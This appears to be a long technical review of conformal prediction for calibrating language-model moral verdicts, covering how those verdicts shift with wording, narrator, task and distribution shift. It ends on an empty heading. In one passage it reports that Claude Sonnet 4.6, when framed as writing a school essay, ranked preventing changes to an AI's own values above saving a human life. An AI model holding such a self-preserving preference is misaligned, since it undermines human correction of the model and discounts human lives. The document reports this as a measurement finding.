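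A researcher can deliberately repeat a scenario by giving a language model the same prompt in new conversations. Enough repeated answers give an ordinary confidence interval for that prompt's verdict probability, without any assumption about other scenarios. Even one repetition per scenario helps distinguish a model with fixed verdicts from one that chooses between two verdicts at random. If the researcher asks about 20 scenarios twice each, the first model always gives 20 matching pairs, while the second does so about once in a million attempts.

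Repetition is harder when the target is a human rating, because each extra rating requires another person. Recruiting a panel for each of a million new messages is impractical, but a researcher may be able to collect two ratings for each calibration scenario, which is enough for a guarantee stronger than marginal coverage.

### Limiting how often coverage is poor

Lee, Barber and Willett, who developed hierarchical conformal prediction, also propose a stricter version of it in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*. They call it HCP². Let $a(x)$ be the probability that the interval for scenario $x$ misses the rating of a randomly chosen person, once the calibration data have fixed the threshold. Marginal coverage limits the average of $a(x)$ to $\alpha$. HCP² limits the average of its square:

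$$\mathbb{E}\big[a(X_{n+1})^2\big] \le \alpha^2$$

This is second-moment coverage. Squaring gives more weight to scenarios with poor coverage. In the opening example, $a(x)$ is 0 for four fifths of scenarios and 0.5 for the rest. Its average is 0.1, as required, but the average of its square is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, five times the limit of 0.01.

The method works because the interval misses both of two independent ratings of a scenario with probability $a(x)^2$. For every pair of ratings of the same calibration scenario, HCP² keeps the smaller of the two errors, since both errors exceed a threshold exactly when the smaller one does. The threshold is then

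$$T = \min\left\{t : \frac{1}{K+1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{\binom{N_k}{2}}\sum_{i<j}\mathbf{1}\{\min(s_{k,i}, s_{k,j}) \le t\} \ge 1-\alpha^2\right\}$$

where $K$ is the number of calibration scenarios with at least two ratings, $N_k$ is the number of ratings of scenario $k$, and $s_{k,i}$ is the error on rating $i$. For $\alpha = 0.1$, the calibration scenarios' total weight has to reach 99% instead of 90%, so HCP² needs at least 99 scenarios, compared with nine for the original method.

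The theorem requires that the scenarios be independent random draws, and that the ratings of each scenario be too. Its guarantee is an average over the kind of scenario that receives at least two ratings. This is the whole population if the number of ratings doesn't depend on the scenario. But if the researcher collects second ratings only for contested scenarios, the guarantee covers only those.

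Markov's inequality turns each guarantee into a limit on how many scenarios can have poor coverage. Marginal coverage implies that $a(x)$ reaches $c\alpha$ in at most $1/c$ of scenarios, while second-moment coverage lowers this to $1/c^2$. For $\alpha = 0.1$, the limits are:

| Coverage for the scenario | Largest possible share, marginal guarantee | Largest possible share, second-moment guarantee |
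|---|---|---|
| 80% or less | 50% | 25% |
| 70% or less | 33% | 11% |
| 50% or less | 20% | 4% |
| 0% | 10% | 1% |

The opening example, with 50% coverage on a fifth of scenarios, is as bad as marginal coverage allows. (These limits average over calibration sets as well as scenarios.)

Raising the marginal coverage target from 90% to 99% gives second-moment coverage without repeated ratings, because the square of a probability is never larger than the probability. However, this widens every interval, even if the original intervals already covered every scenario equally well. HCP² uses the data to widen them only as much as necessary.

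How much HCP² widens the prediction sets depends on the nonconformity score. Lee, Barber and Willett ran simulations with a target of 80% coverage, which limits the average squared miss rate to 0.04. When the outcomes were equally variable everywhere, the original method already met this limit and HCP² changed almost nothing. When the outcomes were five times as variable in some cases as in others, the original method still had 80% coverage, but its average squared miss rate was 0.111. HCP² reduced this to 0.041, within sampling error of the limit, by raising average coverage to 90%.

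Dividing each error by the outcome's predicted variability solved most of the problem by itself. The original method's average square fell to 0.041, and HCP² raised average coverage by less than one percentage point. For moral ratings, the equivalent would be to divide the model's error on each scenario by a prediction of how much people will disagree about that scenario.

The clearest figures on width come from a test on a simplified weather simulation, also with a target of 80%. HCP² increased the average width from 1.49 to 1.58, or about 6%, for forecasts of the near future, but more than doubled it, from 10.4 to 22.0, for forecasts ten times as far ahead. In the longer forecasts, the original method's misses were heavily concentrated in some starting conditions, and HCP² reduced the average squared miss rate from 0.170 to 0.048. Both tasks divided errors by predicted variability, so doing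 this doesn't always keep the increase in width small.

### Guarantees for groups of scenarios

A more practical compromise is to guarantee coverage for groups of scenarios that the researcher defines in advance, such as questions about medicine, promises or theft. The simplest method, Mondrian conformal prediction, computes a separate threshold for each group from that group's calibration scenarios. If the scenarios in a group are exchangeable, the ordinary proof of coverage applies to that group.

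In the opening example, separate thresholds would give intervals of ±0.9 for easy scenarios and ±3.6 for contested ones. Both groups would have 90% coverage, and the average width would fall from 4 to 2.9 because most scenarios are easy. But the researcher has to know which group a new scenario belongs to before seeing any human ratings of it. The researcher knows the topic in advance but not whether people will disagree. Scenarios could instead be grouped by how evenly the model's answers split, if that predicts human disagreement.

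Each group also needs its own calibration data. With 100 scenarios, a group's coverage is typically within about three percentage points of the target, but ten groups of that size need 1,000 rated scenarios.

Ye, Pan and Li (2026), in *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling*, tested a related method on language models. They sampled several answers to each question, scored them with a second model, and kept those whose scores passed a threshold, aiming for a set that contained at least one correct answer with a stated probability. Their method fits a threshold that changes smoothly with features of the question, such as its estimated difficulty, instead of a separate threshold for each group. It then applies a conformal correction.

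They first used artificial data, with 10,000 calibration questions, 50 sampled answers per question and a coverage target of 90%:

| Threshold | Overall coverage | Coverage in the worst difficulty group | Average answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same for every question | 90.2% | 57.4% | 16.7 |
| Varies with difficulty, no conformal correction | 90.2% | 84.3% | 15.7 |
| Varies with difficulty, with conformal correction | 90.3% | 88.7% | 15.5 |

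A researcher who checked only the overall coverage would have seen no difference between the three methods.

The results on real questions are weaker. On school mathematics problems, the target was 95% coverage. In the worst-covered of five difficulty groups, coverage rose from 79.9% with a single threshold to 88.5% with the new method. The version without the conformal correction did equally well, and keeping only the top-ranked answer achieved 86.5%.

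Part of the shortfall from 95% may come from the choice of features. The method guarantees coverage only for groups that its features can describe. To cover five groups, the features must include an indicator for each one, equal to 1 inside the group and 0 outside. Ye and colleagues used the estimated difficulty and its square, which can't describe five groups with sharp boundaries. Their choice of features also mattered on trivia questions, where the target was 70%. For one version of the method, coverage in the worse of two groups ranged from 53% to 69% depending on the features.

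Some methods, like Jung and colleagues' selective judging, certify a threshold with a stated confidence. If a researcher uses them to certify a separate threshold for each group, the chance that at least one threshold misses its target grows with the number of groups, just as the chance of at least one error grows with separate confidence intervals for many scenarios. For ten independent groups certified with 95% confidence each, that chance can be as high as 40%. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) therefore applies a Bonferroni correction.

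Groups that nobody defined in advance have much weaker protection. One way to protect them is to raise marginal coverage. At 98%, any group that makes up at least a fifth of scenarios has at least 90% coverage, because even if every miss fell in that group, the misses would affect at most a tenth of its scenarios. Extending the same protection to groups as small as 1% of scenarios takes 99.9% marginal coverage, which may make the intervals too wide to use.

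Choosing the groups therefore partly means deciding who or what needs protection. *CS-WCP* (2026), which develops prediction sets for language models used as judges, warns that group definitions can hide demographic differences and recommends a fairness review for each application. For example, grouping a moral survey only by topic would not extend the guarantee to a religious minority among the raters.

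## How much do value judgements change with wording, narrator and task?

Suppose a researcher has calibrated an interval on A/B questions about everyday conflicts, and a company wants the same model to judge such conflicts in news articles. The interval is useful to the company only if the model judges conflicts similarly in both settings, and only experiments can show whether it does.

A verdict can change for three reasons. The model samples its answers at random, so identical prompts can get different verdicts. The verdict may also depend on an irrelevant detail of the wording, such as which option comes first. Or the prompt may change who tells the story or what the answer is for, which may be a good reason to answer differently.

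### The case for stable values

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) argued that large language models have coherent values that show up across many separate choices. They wrote short descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time and asked which state of the world the model would prefer, A or B. By default, they used about 9,000 of the 124,750 possible pairs and collected 20 answers to each, ten in each order.

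From these choices they estimated a utility for each outcome, a number that represents how much the model favours it. Their statistical model treats the utility of an outcome $x$ as a random draw from a bell curve with mean $m_x$ and variance $v_x$. When the alternative is $y$, the model picks $x$ with probability

$$\Phi\left(\frac{m_x - m_y}{\sqrt{v_x + v_y}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi(x)$ is the area under the standard bell curve to the left of $x$. If the two means differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose the better outcome 84% of the time.

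The fitted utilities predicted 92.0% of GPT-4o's choices on pairs not used in the fitting, compared with 50.3% for a simulated model that chose at random. Among the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples contained a cycle, in which a model prefers the first outcome to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first.

The order of the options can't explain these results. A model that always answered "A" would choose each outcome in half of its answers, because each outcome comes first half the time. GPT-4o gave its more common choice 90.3% of the time on average, so order alone could have determined the answers for at most about a fifth of the pairs.

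However, the left-out pairs used the same wording as the others, so the 92.0% shows only that a model's answers to some pairs predict its answers to other pairs. They may not predict its answers to a different kind of prompt. Many pairs were probably also easy, since the list included both a coffee mug and $5,000. Mazeika and colleagues did test other wordings. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) reports that the utilities remained coherent when Mazeika's team translated the prompts into seven languages, changed the capitalisation, phrasing or option labels, or put unrelated text before the question.

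Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, found similar stability in decisions about realistic situations. They took 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit and had two language models write possible actions, each expressing one of ten values such as security, benevolence or power. They arranged the actions into 15,000 four-option questions. Ten models from American and Chinese companies answered the questions under five versions of the instructions. The models also filled in a standard psychological questionnaire that asks how closely 40 short statements describe the respondent.

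Across the five versions, each value's share of decisions had a standard deviation equal to 2.5% of its average, compared with 9.3% for the questionnaire scores. A value chosen 10% of the time would typically vary by about a quarter of a percentage point, and a questionnaire score of 4 out of 6 by almost 0.4. Part of the difference may come from the questionnaire instructions, which were not fully equivalent. One version asked about the model's "personality" and another about its reasoning patterns and decision-making tendencies.

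The 2.5% is good evidence about averages over thousands of scenarios but weak evidence about any single scenario. If rewording the instructions moved 1,000 answers from security to benevolence and another 1,000 from benevolence to security, neither value's share would change. A researcher could therefore report a narrow interval for how often a model favours benevolence, but could not assume that its verdict on a particular family quarrel would stay the same after rewording.

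The questionnaire also predicted the decisions poorly. The models' questionnaire scores correlated at only 0.32 with the values they favoured in the scenarios, compared with 0.41 for 47 people who took both tests. These correlations are imprecise because they compare only ten values, but *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (Shen, Singh and colleagues, 2025) also found a weak relationship. It compared models' answers to survey questions about values with their ratings of actions in matching scenarios, and most of the correlations were between 0.1 and 0.3. A prediction interval for a model's decisions should therefore be based on decisions rather than on the model's answers to questions about its values.

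### Rewording without changing the question

Shen and colleagues also varied the form of 206 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of public attitudes. They used three prompt styles, reversed the order of the answer options and replaced the option labels. The models' answers often changed, whether the researchers read them from the probability of the option's label, the probability of its full text, or sampled replies. Larger open models were more stable, but the researchers still recommend using several prompts and varying the options.

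In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell compared the effect of prompt format on models' answers with the differences between countries. They gave five models 180 survey questions that people in 15 countries had answered. They varied whether the prompt listed the options from most to least agreement or in reverse, and whether it asked for an option's number or its text. These changes often shifted the models' answers by more than the standard deviation between countries in the human data, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. The country that a model appears to resemble could therefore depend on the format the researcher used.

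Khan and colleagues also re-examined the finding in *Utility Engineering* that GPT-4o valued lives in the United States below lives in China, and lives in China below lives in Pakistan. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives in pairs of countries, drawn from a set of 11. On a four-point scale, which forced it to favour one side, its answers again produced a ranking of countries. On a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint, it chose "no preference" for every pair.

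This does not show that the ranking was noise, since random choices would not produce a consistent ranking. GPT-4o may have a slight preference that appears only when it has to choose, or it may have learned to give the neutral reply whenever one is available. The two scales measure different things. The forced choice is relevant to a system that must allocate a scarce resource, and the neutral option is relevant to a system that may decline to rank people.

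Yes-or-no questions are especially sensitive to form. Huang, whose study of twenty dilemmas supplied an earlier example, worked out which part of the form is responsible. Let $p_+$ be the probability that a model favours breaking a moral rule for the greater good when "yes" expresses that verdict ("Do you approve?"), and $p_-$ the probability when "no" expresses it ("Do you oppose?"). Two simple combinations separate the model's stance from the pull of the answer:

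$$z = p_+ + p_- - 1, \qquad b = p_+ - p_-$$

The stance $z$ is the probability that the model favours breaking the rule, averaged over wordings and the two questions, then rescaled to run from −1 to 1. The bias $b$ is zero if the model gives the same verdict on both questions. If a model favours breaking the rule with probability 0.2 when that means saying "yes" and 0.8 when it means saying "no", then $z$ is 0 and $b$ is −0.6, so the model has no overall stance but a strong tendency to say "no".

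Huang also put "yes" first in half the prompts and "no" first in the other half, which separates a preference for a word from a preference for a position. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning, the average bias was −0.91 when "yes" came first, of which −0.70 came from a preference for the word "no" and −0.21 from a preference for the second position. The estimate uses fewer complete sets of answers than Huang had planned. In a survey, this model would have appeared to disapprove of almost everything if it were asked only whether it approved, and to approve of almost everything if it were asked only whether it opposed.

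Balancing the wordings misses some biases. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna, also without reasoning, looked nearly unbiased on the yes/no questions, at −0.08. But when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B, the model favoured whichever option affirmed the question's statement, by 0.42. Newer models were not consistently better than older ones.

The biases were largest for dilemmas where a model only slightly favoured one answer, and they disappeared where it strongly favoured one. A researcher who surveyed only obvious wrongs could therefore wrongly assume that the model's verdicts on contested dilemmas were also robust to wording.

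Huang's results also suggest that models have fairly stable stances to measure. When models stated a decision in their own words and a second model classified it, the verdicts had a median correlation of 0.87 across dilemmas with separate numerical ratings of the same courses of action. Classifiers from two model families agreed on 99.3% of the replies.

### Six languages and a misleading "yes"

Huang, Lu and Cai (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, extended this work to six languages. They asked eight models about up to 105 short stories and collected 1.1 million replies. They asked for a free sentence, a sentence beginning with a verdict, a sentence beginning with "yes" or "no", or a letter standing for a full statement. Most ways of asking and scoring gave similar results, with median correlations of at least 0.90 across stories.

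The exception was a "yes" or "no" answer to a negative question. If someone asks "Do you not agree with what Finn did?", an English speaker who disagrees might reply "Yes, I disagree" or "No, I don't agree". Conventions also differ between languages. A scoring program that always counts "yes" as agreement will misread some of these replies.

Huang, Lu and Cai scored the same replies twice, once from the opening word and once from the whole sentence. The two scores gave opposite verdicts in 3.3% of replies to ordinary questions and 31.3% of replies to negative questions. For the negative questions, the correlation between the resulting story scores was only 0.67. The full-sentence scores still agreed closely with the models' free answers (0.94), so the models had mostly kept their verdicts. Scoring by the opening word had misclassified them, and collecting more answers would not correct that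 error.

Verdicts were also fairly consistent across languages. The same model in two languages had an average correlation of 0.88 across stories, compared with 0.81 for two different models in the same language. These correlations overstate agreement because almost every model condemns the serious wrongs and accepts the harmless acts. The average change in a story's score is more useful for calibration, and it was 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1 when the same model judged the story in another language. An interval of ±0.05 estimated from English answers would therefore often miss the score in another language. Some of the change may come from translation, since the stories were machine-translated and no native speaker reviewed the Korean or French versions.

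### Changing the narrator and the instructions

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* provides the most direct comparison of random variation, rewording and context. The researchers collected 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask strangers who is to blame. A language model then rewrote each post in 11 ways. Three were surface edits, such as changing the weather or deleting a sentence. Two retold the story outside the forum's format, in the first or third person, and six added a remark meant to sway the verdict.

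Four other models gave 129,156 judgements on the rewritten posts, assigning blame to the narrator, the other party, both or neither. The researchers counted a flip whenever a verdict differed from the model's most common verdict across three runs on the original post. In a smaller test with 100 original posts, they changed only the instructions, either asking for the explanation before the verdict or moving the instructions to the system message, a separate text that sets up the model's task.

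| Model | Three runs not unanimous | Surface edits | Retold in first or third person | Explanation first | Instructions in system message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 17.2% | 21% | 39% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 22.8% | 13% | 11% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 27.0% | 27% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 30.2% | 30% | 21% |

The verdict differs after surface edits in 7.5% of cases on average. The researchers conclude that this is largely within the models' ordinary inconsistency, which averages 8.3%. But the two figures are not directly comparable, because the 8.3% counts a scenario if any of three runs disagrees, which gives more chances for a mismatch than the 7.5%, which compares one new answer with the most common verdict. If the runs only ever give two different verdicts for a scenario, one more run on the original post would differ from the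 most common verdict a third to two thirds as often as the three runs disagree, or in about 3% to 6% of cases. Surface edits therefore probably do change a few verdicts, though far fewer than retelling the story.

Retelling the posts changed 24.3% of verdicts, but most of this effect may come from removing the forum's familiar slang and customs rather than from changing the narrator's point of view. The original posts were already in the first person, and a first-person retelling without the forum's vocabulary still changed 21.3% of verdicts. The third-person retelling changed 27.3%, only six percentage points more. The instructions for judging also varied with the format of the story.

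The instructions mattered about as much as the retelling, even though they added no facts about the conflict. When the researchers sent only the post, with no instructions to judge it, the inferred verdict differed from the usual one in 55% of cases. Classification accounts for some of these differences, since two people who sorted a sample of the free replies into five categories agreed on only 66% of them. But the change was too large for classification alone to explain. The share of replies blaming only the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2%, and many replies offered sympathy and practical advice instead.

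The more a model's answers varied when it was asked about the original post repeatedly, the more often its verdict changed when the post was rewritten, with correlations between 0.23 and 0.49. These correlations are strong enough to help choose which scenarios to test in several wordings, but too weak to replace the test. In 37.9% of the dilemmas, the verdict stayed the same after surface edits but changed when the story was retold.

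The six added remarks are harder to call harmless rewording. In one, the narrator says that most people they talked to say they overreacted. Such remarks raised the share of verdicts against the narrator by 4.3 percentage points. Other people's reactions may be evidence about what happened, so a careful human judge might also change their mind.

### One choice in five writing tasks

Trhlik and colleagues directly tested the effect of context by keeping the choice the same and changing the task around it. In the neutral version, a model chose between two options. In the others, it made the choice while working on a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a script for a video blog. A line before the question named the task, and a line after it told the model to reason within that task before answering A or B. Five models, ranging from the small Llama-3.1-8B to Claude Sonnet 4.6, made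 over 1.2 million choices.

In the first experiment, Trhlik and colleagues had models compare 15 countries on six traits, such as having "better vibes" or a higher life expectancy. They tested every pair of tasks for each model and trait, and found a statistically significant difference in 37% of the 300 comparisons. For Llama-3.3-70B, changing the task made a significant difference in 22 of 60 comparisons. Paraphrasing the prompt did so in 3 of 30 and changing the temperature in 8 of 150, about as many as chance would produce. This is good evidence that task matters more than phrasing for Llama-3.3-70B, but they didn't run these controls on the other models, and 30 paraphrasing comparisons are too few for a precise estimate.

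The second experiment repeated the method of *Utility Engineering* with 50 outcomes, including deaths averted in seven regions, sums of money, animals saved, and an AI system avoiding shutdown. Each model compared all 1,225 pairs 20 times in every task, and Trhlik and colleagues fitted separate utilities for each task.

The broad ranking of outcomes barely changed between tasks. The average correlation between the rankings from two tasks was 0.96, and an outcome typically moved by two or three places out of 50. Any task would show that a model prefers curing Alzheimer's disease to nuclear war, but the order within a category was less stable. For Qwen3-30B, the correlation between rankings of the human-life outcomes fell to 0.42 for the least similar pair of tasks.

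Exchange rates between outcomes changed more. Trhlik and colleagues set the utility of "no change" to zero and divided the utility of one outcome by that of another, which gives a rate such as how many lives in one region are worth one life elsewhere. For each pair of outcomes, they then divided the largest of the five tasks' rates by the smallest. The median of this ratio across pairs, averaged over the five models, was 2.47.

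| Model | Outcomes whose rank changed significantly between at least two tasks | Median ratio of largest to smallest exchange rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44% | 1.69 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 60% | 2.15 |
| Qwen3-30B | 70% | 2.33 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 60% | 2.49 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 3.68 |

The 2.47 figure overstates the difference between two typical tasks because it compares the two most extreme of five. For an average pair of tasks, the rates differed by a factor of about 1.55. Sampling noise would also make the largest of five estimates exceed the smallest even if the task had no effect. If noise typically moved each rate up or down by a factor of 1.5, noise alone would produce a median ratio of about 2.5. The noise is probably much smaller than that for most pairs, because each task included 980 choices involving each outcome. Repeating one task five times would measure it.

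Rates are also unstable when the outcome in the denominator has a utility close to zero, since a tiny change in that utility can then double the rate. This may explain why one pair in twenty had a ratio of 38 or more. Rates between human lives and large sums of money mostly avoid this problem, but the largest was still almost twice the smallest at the median.

When the task was a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing a change to an AI's own values above preventing one human death for six of the seven regions. It did so for two regions when the task was a video script, and for none in the other three tasks. A safety test that used only the neutral question would have missed this.

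The neutral question also summarised the other tasks poorly. Only the Reddit task gave more divergent rankings of outcomes. In the country experiment, all five models were more favourable to rich countries in the neutral version than they were on average across tasks. The bare A/B question that most surveys use is therefore one context among several, and there is no reason to expect its answers to fall in the middle.

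### Measurement error or context-dependent values?

On one view, the differences between tasks are measurement error. The relative worth of lives in two regions should not depend on whether the answer will appear in an essay or a video. If a model's answer does depend on this, each task gives a distorted reading of whatever value the model has, and the researcher should average across tasks to remove the distortions.

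On the other view, the model's values depend on context. People speak differently to a child, a judge and a friend, and some questions have different good answers in different settings. Trhlik and colleagues favour this view, partly because the shifts were systematic. For example, all five models moved towards poorer countries in the video task. But a systematic shift can still be an error, as Sonnet 4.5's preference for the word "no" shows. The models may also have been choosing what would suit the assignment or please the user, and Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments can't distinguish this from a change in the models' own preferences.

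Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, combine the two views by describing each model's values as a distribution around a centre. They put 150,000 questions to each of 106 models and attribute the variation to the model's training, the context in the prompt and any reasoning before the answer. In 11 of 21 representative models, the answers were less spread out than those of people in the most uniform national group in the comparison, so a model can vary with context and still have a recognisable centre.

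The choice between these views determines what an interval should cover. Suppose that, over a very large number of answers, a model calls an act wrong 90% of the time in the neutral version, 80% in a news article, 75% in a school essay, 60% in a video script and 45% in a Reddit post.

If the differences are error, the target is the average over all the contexts that matter, and these five are a sample of them. Their average is 0.70, with a standard 95% interval from 0.48 to 0.92, assuming that contexts vary along a bell curve. As with a small sample of wordings, collecting more answers in the same five contexts would not narrow the interval. An interval based on the neutral version alone would be very narrow and would not contain the average.

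If the values depend on context, there are five separate targets, and each needs its own interval. With 265 answers in each context, Hoeffding's formula with a Bonferroni correction gives a margin of ±0.1 for all five at once. The company can answer its question about news articles directly from these intervals, but they give no guarantee for a sixth context, such as legal advice. If the five contexts were a random sample from a larger population, the range from 0.45 to 0.90 would contain the probability for a newly drawn context only about two times in three.

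A researcher does not always have to decide which view is right. The company needs the figure for news articles whether the model's answers there are distorted or sincere, because its readers will see those answers. Even in news articles, though, the verdict may depend on which option comes first or whether the question asks about approval or opposition. The researcher should therefore vary these details across the news prompts and average over them, so that the interval reflects the task rather than the form of the question.

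## What remains of the guarantee when the prompts or the model change?

A company has calibrated a 90% interval for human ratings on short, neutral descriptions of moral conflicts. Such descriptions make up 70% of what its users send. The other 30% are long first-person stories, for which the interval contains the human rating only 60% of the time. Overall coverage is then 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 60% = 81%.

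The calibration data don't show this loss because they contain no stories. If the company knew from its logs that 30% of prompts were stories, but had no human ratings of them, it could conclude only that coverage was at least 63%, which is what coverage would be if the interval missed every rating of a story.

### A bound on the lost coverage

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to the same event:

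$$d_{\mathrm{TV}}(P, Q) = \max_A |P(A) - Q(A)|$$

The total variation distance between two distributions is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they share no outcomes. Suppose a model's errors are small in 70% of calibration cases, medium in 20% and large in 10%, but in use the shares are 50%, 20% and 30%. The distance is 0.2, because large errors are 20 percentage points more common in use and no other event differs by more. If an interval covers the small and medium errors but not the large ones, its coverage falls by the same 20 points, from 90% to 70%.

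Suppose the calibration cases are independent draws from one distribution and the new case is an independent draw from another. Coverage can then fall by at most the distance between the two distributions of errors. This is because the interval covers the rating when the error is at or below the threshold, and the probability of that event can't differ between the two distributions by more than the distance.

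Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, proved a bound for less tidy data, in which every case may have its own distribution and the cases may depend on each other. The researcher gives each calibration case $i$ a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1, fixed in advance, and computes the threshold from the weighted errors. Let $R$ be the list of all $n+1$ errors, including the new one, and $R^i$ the same list after the new case and case $i$ have swapped places. Then

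$$\text{coverage} \;\ge\; 1-\alpha-\frac{\sum_{i=1}^n w_i\, d_{\mathrm{TV}}(R, R^i)}{1+\sum_{i=1}^n w_i}$$

If the cases are exchangeable, swapping two of them doesn't change their joint distribution, so every distance is zero and the ordinary guarantee holds. Setting all the weights to 1 gives a bound for ordinary split conformal prediction. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove a version for general nonconformity scores, using the fact that the distance between two lists of scores is at most the distance between the datasets they were computed from.

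For independent cases, each distance in the formula is at most $2d_i - d_i^2$, where $d_i$ is the distance between the error distributions of case $i$ and the new case. Suppose 500 of 1,000 calibration cases are recent and have the same error distribution as the new case, while the other 500 are older and their error distributions are at a distance of 0.2 from it. The formula's distance for each older case is at most 0.36. With equal weights, the loss of coverage is at most 500 × 0.36/1,001, or 18 percentage points, so a 90% interval has at least 72% coverage. Giving the older cases a weight of 0.1 reduces the possible loss to 3.3 points.

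The same idea works for gradual change. If the error distribution moves by at most 0.0001 from each case to the next, intervals calibrated on 1,000 equally weighted cases could lose up to 10 percentage points of coverage. Giving each case 1% less weight than the one after it reduces the maximum loss to 2 points. On Australian electricity data, Barber and colleagues found that the coverage of ordinary conformal intervals fell far below 90% for a long stretch, while the coverage of weighted intervals stayed close to 90%.

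Smaller weights leave less data for setting the threshold, so the intervals often become wider. If every weight is zero, the bound on the loss is zero too, but the interval covers the whole scale.

### Why the distances are usually unknown

The theorem holds without any assumption about the data, but it is useful only if the distances are small, and data can rarely establish that. Two samples of 1,000 prompts will probably have no prompt in common, whether they come from the same population, where the distance is 0, or from two populations that never overlap, where it is 1.

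Distances between errors are easier to estimate, because each error is a single number. But estimating the error distribution in use requires human ratings of cases from use, and a company with enough of those ratings could calibrate on them directly. Without them, it can't tell whether coverage has risen or fallen. Barber and colleagues point out that coverage falls if outcomes become more variable and rises if they become less variable.

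Under this bound, if the company assumes that the two error distributions are at most 0.05 apart, it can calibrate for 95% coverage to keep at least 90% in use. Barber and colleagues recommend their method when something is already known about how the data change. They think rough knowledge, such as that recent cases are more relevant, is usually enough for choosing weights.

### Thresholds moved to new data

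Measured coverage can fall by much more than five points. Sheng and colleagues calibrated on SummEval's news summaries and tested on DialSumm's dialogue summaries, then did the reverse, with the same judges, criteria and rating scale. The table gives the range of R2CCP's coverage across the three judges. Its coverage had stayed close to 90% when the calibration and test data came from the same data set.

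| Criterion | Calibrated on news, tested on dialogues | Calibrated on dialogues, tested on news |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 18% to 24% | 38% to 67% |
| Fluency | 47% to 79% | 27% to 54% |
| Coherence | 72% to 93% | 48% to 57% |
| Relevance | 82% to 87% | 78% to 83% |

Only one of the 24 combinations of judge, criterion and direction reached 90% coverage. For consistency, the intervals calibrated on news summaries were too narrow for dialogues. They were 0.5 to 0.6 points wide, while intervals calibrated on dialogues needed to be 1.7 to 1.9 points wide to cover about 90% of the dialogue ratings. Sheng and colleagues noticed that coverage was often higher when the calibration ratings were not too skewed towards one end of the scale. Separate teams collected the two sets of human ratings, so some of the loss in coverage may come from the change of raters rather than the change of texts.

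Rules for when a model should answer and when it should defer to a person also fail when the prompts change. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, asked small open models for an answer and a confidence score from 0 to 100. Shen took confidence thresholds chosen to allow at most 20% errors on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and applied them to TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. All five models tested this way exceeded the limit, with error rates from 21% to 51%.

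Only two of the five received a statistical certificate on the science questions, so those two provide the fairest test. Their error rates on TruthfulQA were 21% and 31%. Both accepted 99.8% of the new questions, because the models were almost as confident on the misconceptions as on the science. Every model's median stated confidence was between 80% and 100% on both tests, regardless of how often the model was right.

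Rescaling the confidence scores separately for each test brought one model from 12.6 points over the limit to 0.9, though it answered only about a third of the questions. Another model didn't improve and stayed about 30 points over. Rescaling can't change which answers a model is most confident about, so it can't help if wrong answers get about the same confidence as right ones.

Both studies concern tasks other than moral judgement, so their numbers shouldn't be applied to it. But they show that two data sets can look like versions of the same task and still need very different thresholds.

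### Reweighting when the mix of prompts changes

If only the mix of prompts changes, a researcher can correct for it exactly. This situation is called covariate shift: some kinds of prompt become more common and others less so, but the relationship between a prompt and its outcome stays the same. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) introduced the standard correction, which weights each calibration error by the ratio

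$$w(x) = \frac{\text{probability of prompt } x \text{ in use}}{\text{probability of prompt } x \text{ in calibration}}$$

In the earlier example, a model's errors are spread evenly from 0 to 1 for easy scenarios and from 0 to 4 for contested ones. With 80% easy scenarios in the calibration set, the 90% threshold is 2. If only 40% of the scenarios in use are easy, intervals of ±2 still cover all the easy scenarios but only half of the contested ones, so coverage falls to 70%. The correct weights are 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 for easy scenarios and 0.6/0.2 = 3 for contested ones. Using them raises the threshold to 3.3, which restores 90% coverage.

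The correction makes the calibration set less informative. A common rule of thumb for its effective size is

$$\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

With 800 easy and 200 contested scenarios, the 1,000 weighted errors determine the threshold about as precisely as 500 unweighted errors would. *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) warns that coverage therefore varies more from one calibration set to the next.

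The ratio must also be known or well estimated. For two labelled groups, the company can count prompts in its logs. For free text, it can train a classifier to distinguish calibration prompts from prompts from actual use. If the classifier was trained on equal numbers of both and gives a prompt a 75% chance of coming from actual use, the estimated ratio is 0.75/0.25 = 3. Coverage then depends on how good the classifier is. The fixed weights of Barber and colleagues are safer in this respect because they lose no coverage if the data turn out to be exchangeable.

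Reweighting can't help if the calibration set has no prompts of the new kind, such as the first-person stories in the opening example. It also fails if the model judges the same scenario differently in its new form. If the researcher defines $x$ as the scenario alone, the old and new cases overlap, but the relationship between $x$ and the model's error has changed. Defining $x$ as the full prompt makes it include the new wording, which the calibration set lacks. Most of the shifts between wordings, narrators and tasks in the studies of value judgements are of this kind.

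### When the question stays the same and the answer changes

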